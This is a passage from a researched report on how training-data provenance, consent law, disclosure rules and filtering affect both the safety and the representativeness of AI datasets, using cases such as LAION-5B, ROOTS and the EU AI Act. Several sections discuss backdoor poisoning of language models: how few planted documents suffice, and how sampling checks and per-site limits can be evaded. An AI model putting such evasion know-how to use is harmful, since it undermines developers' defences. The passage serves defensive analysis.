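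Checks for fraud made some imbalances worse. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave dishonest participants a reason to submit strangers' photographs. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, about a quarter of those that had passed earlier checks. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Older people and people with lighter skin remain under-represented. Keeping the images would have made the dataset look more balanced but included people who had never consented.

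### On whose terms?

Collecting more data from under-represented groups may correct an error, but it may also exploit the people it is meant to include. Google's attempt to improve face recognition in 2019 shows how close correction can come to exploitation. Android Authority reported that the company wanted the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone to protect "as wide a range of people as possible". This was a reasonable aim, since face recognition produces many more false matches for some groups than for others.

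The New York Daily News then reported how contractors had gathered the faces. According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), they had daily quotas and orders to prioritise people with dark skin, and offered $5 gift cards for a scan. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* summarises further allegations by former contractors, who said they had called the scan a "selfie game", rushed people through the consent form, and approached homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media". Google suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

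If the allegations are true, a provenance record listing a signed consent form for every scan could still have been accurate. The scans could also have made the phone fairer, but the people scanned were unlikely to be the ones who benefited, because a homeless person gains little from better security on a new phone. FHIBE also sought out people whom older datasets had neglected, but its participants knew the purpose, received much more than the minimum wage and could withdraw their consent later.

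Even when each person has given proper consent, that consent does not determine how the finished system is used. More accurate face recognition reduces false matches, which have contributed to wrongful arrests of Black people, but it also makes the same people easier to track. Whether being included in the training data helps them depends partly on who uses the system and whether the people included have any say in it.

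Indigenous data governance addresses this by giving communities authority over data about them, in addition to each person's rights. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from speakers of te reo Māori to build speech recognition for the language. It keeps control of the recordings and can refuse uses it thinks would not benefit Māori. The Inuit developers who want their community to keep control of their language technology have a similar aim.

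Current opt-out signals cannot express such a claim. Each site owner writes a separate robots.txt that covers only that site, so if one speaker's blog allows crawling, a developer can train on it even if most of the community objects. But a community's members may disagree about who should decide for them, and withholding a large archive could leave general-purpose chatbots much worse at a small language. The community may accept this loss if it can build its own tools, as Te Hiku has done.

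Developers could avoid many of these disputes by using only text that is out of copyright or licensed to them. The objection is that such text skews towards older or wealthier sources. A book published in the United States in 1931 can stay under copyright until the end of 2026, so out-of-copyright books mostly show how people wrote a century ago, and who could get published then. Newer text requires a licence. The audit of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets provides some evidence against a general skew, because the datasets licensed for commercial use were slightly more varied in language than the non-commercial ones. But a company that buys text has to negotiate with each seller, and one contract with a large publisher costs much less to arrange than 10,000 contracts with small clinics.

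## What do laws require about data origin and coverage?

Lawmakers now regulate some matters that developers used to settle privately or by contract. Disclosure rules concern where data came from, integrity rules concern tampering and harmful material, and coverage rules concern the people a system will affect. The European Union has the most demanding coverage rule, but it applies only to high-risk systems and not until December 2027. The main rules and guidance compare as follows:

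| Rule | Who it applies to | From | Origin of data | Tampering or harmful material | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Companies that provide systems for hiring, medical devices and similar uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep track of it | Guard against poisoning | Use "sufficiently representative" data |
| EU, general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | Publish a summary | Describe how they removed illegal content | Describe the languages |
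| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | January 2026 | Publish a summary | Describe any cleaning | Nothing specific |
| China, generative AI standard | Generative AI services for the public | 2024, and as a national standard since November 2025 | Keep records for each source | Reject sources with too much forbidden material | Use several sources for each language |
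| US and allied security advice | Voluntary | May 2025 | Track it | Use hashes and signatures, remove anomalies | Check for statistical bias |
| STANDING Together, for health data | Voluntary | December 2024 | Document it | Nothing specific | Document who is missing |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it. Organisations that use the system are called deployers.

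The European Commission's *Article 10* sets the current rules on data. Providers must manage the origin of their data, the original purpose of any personal data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must also examine the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and consider their assumptions about what the data measures. A similar American rule would have required the company behind the software that ranked patients by predicted cost to consider whether cost was a good measure of medical need.

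Article 10 also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Act ties representativeness to the system's intended purpose and the people it will assess. The provider defines that purpose, so a company that sells a hiring tool only for use in Portugal needs data that suits Portuguese applicants. The article gives no figure for "sufficiently". Technical standards could make the requirement more precise, but they are late.

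Removing errors from a dataset can make it less representative, because accurate records from a small group may look like errors. The article does not specify which goal takes priority.

Article 15 addresses poisoning by requiring measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 specifically requires a provider to test whether its defences against poisoning remove small groups' data, though the bias examination under Article 10 could reveal this.

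Many companies will build high-risk systems on another company's general-purpose model, whose pretraining corpus they cannot inspect. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to giving the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. A provider of hiring software could therefore get more detail than the public does, but that depends on what the two sides consider necessary.

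These duties were due to start in August 2026 for hiring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late standards and unprepared national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 for years without its provider ever examining the training data under Article 10, although ordinary anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

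### Testing a hiring tool by ethnicity

Testing whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of personal data, which also include health and political opinions. The original Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use such data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The exception already applies, so providers can start testing for bias well before they are required to.

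Suppose a vendor wants to test a tool that shortlists job applicants. Article 4a sets six conditions, in addition to ordinary data protection law:

1. The vendor has to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It could try pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but these might miss bias linked to real differences in schooling or career history.
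2. It has to limit re-use of the ethnicity records and protect them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It has to control and document access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the records.
4. It may not send the records to other parties or let them have access.
5. It has to delete the records once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
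6. It has to record why it strictly needed the ethnicity data and why other data could not achieve the same purpose.

Read literally, the fourth condition would stop an employer from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor. The employer might then have to run the test itself, which the amendment now allows.

In an invented example, the tool shortlists 270 of 900 majority applicants (30%) and 18 of 100 minority applicants (18%). The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The vendor would still have to check whether qualifications explain it. With only ten minority applicants, the margin would be about 24 points, and a 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

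Combining records from many employers would help, but the fourth condition makes that difficult. The vendor could wait for more people to apply, but only until the retention period for the earlier records ends. After correcting the bias, it must delete the records, so it would need new ones to test a later version. These safeguards protect everyone's data, but they make testing hardest for the smallest groups.

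The European Union bases the wider permission on substantial public interest instead of each person's consent, arguing that correcting bias protects people from discrimination. Its example is software that assesses applicants for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting services. The permission also lets developers use the group records that reweighting and group DRO need.

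Data protection authorities were more cautious. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the draft. According to the National Law Review, they wanted sensitive data still to be used only where strictly necessary, within clear limits and with robust safeguards. Mondaq reports that they supported making the Act easier to apply, provided this did not weaken fundamental rights.

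The final text requires strict necessity and keeps the original exception's safeguards, but it covers far more organisations, so the concern about scope remains. European Digital Rights and other civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which includes Article 4a, as a rollback of fundamental rights.

Records of people's ethnicity can cause harm if they leak or if someone later uses them for another purpose. The case for accepting this risk depends on whether organisations correct the bias they find. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for anyone else.

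### The EU's public summary

Providers of general-purpose models don't have to make their data representative, but they do have to publish a summary of it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what to include, from pretraining through fine-tuning:

- the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in one of three broad ranges
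- the languages, and any national or demographic characteristics if that information is relevant and readily available
- each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type
- the provider's crawlers, how they behave, and the 10% of domains that supplied the most content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- any use of customers' data, and the models that generated any synthetic data
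- measures for respecting opt-outs and removing illegal content.

The European Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. But the template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of data, partly to protect trade secrets. For example, a summary could name English and Javanese even if the corpus contained thousands of times as much English. The template's middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it covers both the nearly 6 trillion tokens in the final Olmo mix and a corpus one five-thousandth of that size.

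The template also doesn't require providers to disclose most of the filtering that affects coverage. They must describe measures against illegal content, but not how they select data to make a model more capable. They could therefore use a quality classifier that discards most writing in a dialect without disclosing it.

The summary would probably not help the Nigerian clinic find out whether a model learned from its page on burns. If the provider got the page from Common Crawl, it would name Common Crawl as a public dataset and would not have to list the domains in it. If the provider's own crawler collected the page, the clinic's site would probably be too small to appear in the list of top domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell site owners on request whether they used a site, but this is voluntary.

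### What providers have published

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found on 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although its document did not claim to be the official summary. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data to train the model by stating only that it follows the laws on personal information.

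The scores measure how well a provider filled in the summary template, not how good its data is or whether the model works equally well for everyone. The image model Bria 3.2 scored 87% and 95% partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires little detail.

Most of the large companies published summaries as enforcement approached or after it began. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which crawls, so outsiders could not look up the pages.

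AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 more models that appear to need one. The best grades went mainly to small or open projects. Summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored no higher than C+ for either transparency or usefulness. These grades are consistent with the low voluntary disclosure reported in the transparency index, but they are based on one research group's reading of the law. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

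### California and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 also requires a public summary, but the summary describes individual datasets and follows its own format. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers have to describe the sources of the data, when they collected it, whether collection continues, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The summary must also address data cleaning and synthetic data. The law does not require developers to report which languages or groups of people the data covers.

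Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with California's AB 2013 before the appeal hearing, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, learned from a particular drawing. A summary of the training data might identify a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

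xAI sued California in December 2025. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, that the law is too vague and takes its property without compensation. It also claims that the required disclosures violate its right to free speech.

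In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. On appeal, California argued that the summaries are commercial speech, factual information that helps customers choose between products (brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). US courts generally allow governments more room to regulate commercial speech than other kinds.

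Researchers urging a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law argued that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its data. They say undisclosed training data can contain personal information, illegal material or leaked test questions (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

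The trade-secret argument seems weaker against disclosing a high-level summary than against disclosing the exact mix of a corpus. But outsiders would need that mix to judge coverage, and California's law will not provide it even if the state wins.

### China's combined rules

China covers disclosure, harmful content and diversity in one set of requirements, although developers report to the authorities, not the public. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, developers need a licence, contract or collection record for each source, depending on how they got the data. They may not collect material if its owner has explicitly prohibited collection, for example through robots.txt.

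Developers also have to sample each source before using it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes forbidden political speech, they have to reject the whole source. Rejecting a forum with a million posts, 6% of them forbidden, would also exclude 940,000 permitted posts. The rule resembles the word list that removed whole pages from C4, but it removes entire sites.

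The coverage rule requires more than one source for each language and for each type of data. This makes a corpus less dependent on any single publisher, but it does not guarantee that the sources represent different people. For example, several sources of Tibetan text could all be state media.

The document also requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must pass. A sample of this size gives a good estimate of how common forbidden material is, but it would almost never catch a planted backdoor. If a corpus of 3.15 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the sample would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including even one of them.

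### Official advice

Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They advise organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, and protect data with hashes and digital signatures. They also recommend that curators of datasets consisting of web links publish a hash of each item.

The agencies also treat statistical bias as a data security risk and advise developers to use representative data. But they recommend removing anomalies before training, and developers who do this should check which groups lose data.

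STANDING Together, an international project on health data, focuses on coverage. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations, published in December 2024. Under these recommendations, dataset makers should document which groups are included or missing, how they assigned people to groups, and known sources of bias. In the melanoma example, they would record which patients had never seen a dermatologist. Developers who use the data should identify groups at risk of harm and test how well their systems work for those groups.

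### Have the rules changed any models?

There is no good evidence yet that these rules have made models fairer or safer. The EU's coverage duties do not apply yet, and Blankvoort and colleagues assessed documents rather than models.

The EU's delay may eventually allow a useful test. Researchers could give the same job applications to hiring tools that went on sale just before and just after December 2027, then compare how the earlier and later tools treat different groups. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies with poorly examined data have a reason to launch early.

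## When does knowing the source help both safety and representation?

Summaries like those the EU and California require can show roughly where a dataset came from, but repairing a dataset takes records of individual items. The best-known example is the repair of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion captioned image links. Its records helped to remove illegal images but did little to change how the dataset portrays different groups of people.

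### How LAION-5B was repaired

According to LAION (2023), the nonprofit that made the list, the links come from Common Crawl and the list contains no images. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the many sites in the crawl hosted images of child sexual abuse. LAION used filters to catch such material, but some links got through.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for these images mainly by matching hashes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises how a picture looks, so unlike an ordinary hash, it can still match a resized copy. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, which let the researchers identify matches without viewing them. Thiel also found new candidates by using classifiers and searching for pictures similar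 to known ones, and outside organisations then verified these candidates. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images, from sources that included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) describes how it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child protection organisations and other hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford investigation had reported.

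LAION could remove abuse images without opening any suspect links because it already had a hash for each image. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 to protect against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could change the picture behind a link.

LAION calls its figure of 2,236 links to suspected abuse material an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. But the figure covers only exact matches to images already known to be abuse material. Resized copies and unknown images could have been missed, so the original list could have contained more.

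The cleaned release also left out many other links. The lighter version removed 65 million, by combining a high score from an image classifier with suspicious words in the caption, and the stricter version removed 176 million. Because the release removed so many, people who still hold the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing, without learning which few links led to abuse images. But even the lighter version removed about 29,000 other links for each one that matched a hash. Word lists have removed a disproportionate amount of harmless text about some groups, so this filter could have had a similar effect on pictures. LAION's account doesn't break down the removed links by group.

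In 2025, Amazon flagged 1,098,047 possible abuse images in data for its AI models and reported them to the US clearinghouse for such material. An official there called the reports "inactionable" because they included almost nothing about where the images came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon (2026) later wrote to a US senator that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the images and that it had since supplied web addresses for these where it could. Before training, Amazon had removed everything it flagged, which protected its models whether or not it knew the images' sources, but only the addresses could help anyone get the images taken off the web. The scan also removed about 250 harmless items for every confirmed one.

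### The models and the portrayals remained

Cleaning the list did not change any model already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that when LAION published the new version, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway, an AI company, removed one older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face that week, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

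The repair also did not aim to change who appears in the dataset. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from the cleaned version. Only 46% still led to the original image, and these images contained 79,902 usable faces. Software classed 50% to 60% of the faces as white. One program classed 57% to 61% as male, and another more than 70%. Adults aged 20 to 39 were over-represented in both programs' results.

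The part of the dataset with captions in other languages was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, and it had an even larger share of men. So a language label is a poor guide to who is in a picture. This is consistent with the earlier finding that images with non-English captions improve a model's cultural knowledge, because cultural knowledge also includes knowledge of objects such as stoves. The percentages are uncertain because one of the programs recognises white faces more reliably than other faces.

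Captions can be harmful even when the pictures are not. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared captions in an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs with those in the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive text was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, and filtering by image alone left some of this text in place. The rate may have risen because LAION had relaxed its rule on how closely a caption must match its picture.

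Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million people in that dataset. Among images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people classed as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. The share classed as Black was 51% higher, and the share classed as white was 22% lower. A caption describes a whole image, so the person shown could be a victim or a police officer. But a model trained on these images and captions may still learn to associate that person's group with the crime-related word.

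The researchers also tested whether such patterns carry over to models. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women, then measured how strongly a model linked the word with women. A straight-line fit explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias between words, both in Stable Diffusion and in versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is strong evidence that the models' bias follows the data, though they did not retrain a model on altered data to confirm it. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people appeared with each word.

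LAION's records could be used to find a known file but didn't describe the people shown, so the researchers in each of these audits had to guess at those details. Source records help with both safety and representation when they contain information relevant to both.

### Measuring coverage and limiting each source

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset used to train the language model BLOOM, which holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Each document from a source that the project's participants chose is labelled with enough information to trace it back to that source.

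Labels like these let a team measure coverage by adding up the text from each source and language. ROOTS has about 1,322 gigabytes of text in the languages of Europe and Asia, but 0.4 gigabytes in African languages, or about 0.03% of its human-language text. Counting sources would have hidden this gap, because the project's catalogue had at least 21 sources for every category of language it considered.

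The same labels let a developer limit how much any one source contributes. If the developer accepts at most 100 documents from each website, an attacker would need to control at least three sites to plant the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. The limit also keeps a large publisher from dominating the corpus, which can improve coverage.

However, an attacker can register more websites or post on other people's, as the simulations by Graf and colleagues assumed. A per-website limit does not stop someone who leaves one post on each of 250 sites. To stop this, the developer would need to know who wrote each post, which a crawl rarely records.

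A limit on each source's share of the text can also exclude a small language. If no source may supply more than 20% of the text in any language, each language needs at least five sources, so one with only four websites could not be included. China's requirement to use several sources for each language has the same weakness. A developer could allow exceptions for such languages and have people check the text more closely.

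### A separate filter for each language

Labels also let a team set filters separately for each language or source. For ROOTS, native speakers chose the thresholds for web text in 13 languages, using a visualisation tool that showed which documents each threshold would remove. The filters measured features such as repetition, unusual symbols and how hard the text was to predict. Contributors also wrote a word list for their own language, aimed at pornographic spam rather than sexual words in general.

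The filters removed 5.2% of Basque documents, 17.2% of English ones and 48.8% of Bengali ones. These rates alone do not show that the filters were unfair to Bengali, because the Bengali pages may have contained more spam, or the people who set the thresholds may have been stricter with Bengali. To tell the difference, someone who reads Bengali would have to check a sample of the removed pages and count the good ones. The labels make that check easy to organise.

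Setting filters this way also meant that the project could take text from the general web crawl only in the 13 languages for which it had found speakers to choose the settings. The other languages in ROOTS depended on sources that participants had picked. This probably kept out a lot of badly labelled text, but it also excluded good pages in those languages.

### Recording what is missing

A source label describes only the text in a dataset, not what a team rejected or never collected. In *Beyond survivorship bias*, a proposal about drug safety, Dunn and Beltran (2026) use the term "exclusion provenance" for a record of such gaps, which documents why some results were never measured or why nobody can access them.

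Models that predict whether a drug is toxic learn from compounds that chemists chose to test. Chemists often drop a compound early because its structure worries them, which leaves little or no data on whether it would have caused harm. AI systems that design new drugs can propose similar compounds. The toxicity model may then look accurate on past data even though its training data included almost nothing on compounds like these.

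Dunn and Beltran give a hypothetical example:

| Compounds considered | Share with a suspect structure |
|---|---|
| All past proposals | 8% |
| Past proposals that reached full testing | 1% |
| Proposals from a new AI system | 15% |

The AI proposes compounds with this structure slightly less than twice as often as chemists did (15% compared with 8%). Someone with only the test results would see a rise from 1% to 15% and conclude that the AI proposes them 15 times as often. The figures also imply that a compound with this structure was about a ninth as likely as others to be fully tested.

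Reweighting may not solve the problem. An engineer could make the suspect compounds count for 15% of the training data instead of 1% by giving each one a weight of 0.15/0.01, or 15. But the few that passed may be unusually safe. If chemists approved them for reasons that nobody wrote down, reweighting would make the whole group look safer than it is. If chemists had dropped every such compound, there would be no results to reweight.

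A good exclusion record would therefore include how many candidates reached each stage, what rule removed the others, which version was in force and who overrode it. It would also separate safety concerns from other reasons, such as a failed synthesis or a commercial decision. Dunn and Beltran stress that a missing result is not evidence of danger. Chemists may have avoided a structure because of a belief that has since proved wrong.

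The same kind of record would be useful for a web corpus. A log could list each removed page's source, language and reason for removal. A developer who sees little text in some dialect could then find out whether few people had published any, a crawler had missed it, or a filter had removed it. Changing the filter would recover the text only in the last case. A log would also help with the crash recorders that the most violent collisions destroy, because the team would at least know how many crashes had left no recording.

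Exclusion records are often incomplete, and drug companies may regard them as trade secrets. Their benefits are also unproven. Dunn and Beltran propose comparing two ways of making safety decisions that have the same budget and differ only in whether they use the records, but nobody has yet run the comparison.

### Collecting data with communities

BigScience, the project behind ROOTS, had more than a thousand participants. It partnered with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, to find sources. Participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of the finished corpus, and the rest comes from a filtered web crawl.

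There is some evidence that the community's choices changed the content of ROOTS. Laurençon and colleagues compared tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer usually needs more tokens for text unlike the text it was built from. By this measure, news about non-English-speaking regions was similar to ROOTS but not to C4 or the Pile. This comparison does not measure how well a model works. The researchers did not compare BLOOM with a matching model trained only on crawled text, so the effect of the community's choices on BLOOM's performance is unknown.

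Many of the suggested sources never made it into the corpus. The team started with 614 website addresses, most of which participants had proposed to make the English, Spanish and Chinese text more geographically diverse. It looked for their pages in Common Crawl's archive rather than crawling the sites itself. The archive had nothing from 48 of the sites, and another 27 yielded no ordinary web pages. The team then removed duplicates and low-quality text, along with any site that had less than two megabytes left. Only 147 datasets remained, about a quarter of the original number of sites. This record of exclusions is useful because it shows that a site people recommended can still be lost through a gap in the archive or a minimum size requirement.

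Mozilla's Common Voice project collects speech from volunteers, who record themselves reading sentences. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Voting can catch a wrong recording without rejecting an accent merely because it is rare, as long as the listeners know the accent. Voting is less useful against an attacker who can create many accounts and vote for bad recordings.

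Members of Masakhane have labelled text in African languages so that models can learn to recognise the names of people and places. Work like this creates reliable examples where few existed, which improves both the integrity and the coverage of training data.

### When only documented sources count

Accepting only well-documented sources would make poisoning harder and repairs easier, but it would favour institutions with archives, lawyers and staff who can fill in a datasheet. A national library can provide a catalogue and a licence for every text, but a village radio station with years of good writing on its website may have no record of who wrote it.

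Documentation is also an imperfect guide to quality, as the small Wikipedias with many uncorrected machine translations show.

In an invented example, a developer builds a corpus from three sources. A newspaper archive supplies 80,000 pages in English and a university library supplies another 15,000, both with good records. A radio station's website supplies 5,000 pages in Dagbani, a language spoken in Ghana. The website has no records of authors or licences, and 250 of its pages are spam or contain planted text.

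If the developer accepts only documented sources, the corpus loses all 250 bad pages and every page of Dagbani. To keep the language, the developer could add a review tier. The station first gives permission, and then people who read Dagbani check every page. Suppose each page takes two minutes and reviewers earn $15 an hour. The work would take 167 hours and cost $2,500. If the reviewers catch 80% of the bad pages and wrongly reject 4% of the good ones, the options compare as follows:

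| Rule for the radio station | Good Dagbani pages | Bad pages | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 4,750 | 250 | $0 |
| Reject, because it has no records | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Accept 1,000 pages at random | about 950 | about 50 | $0 |
| Review every page | 4,560 | 50 | $2,500 |

A limit of 1,000 pages leaves about as many bad pages as the review does but keeps only a fifth of the good ones. The review costs about 55 cents per good page kept, compared with the roughly $74 per image that Sony spent on FHIBE, though the review establishes much less about the people who created the material.

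The review tier is affordable because the source is small. At the same speed and pay, reading all 3.15 billion web documents behind the Olmo mix would take 105 million hours and cost about $1.6 billion. Developers would have to save human review for scarce text and use automatic filters where plenty of other pages can replace the ones they lose.

Reviewers would also be better at spotting spam than a careful attack. The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant malicious commands read like ordinary text, so the 50 bad pages that remain might include most of the dangerous ones. The developer should therefore keep the station's label on all 4,610 accepted pages. If someone later discovers an attack, the developer can find and recheck those pages, though any model already trained on them might need retraining.
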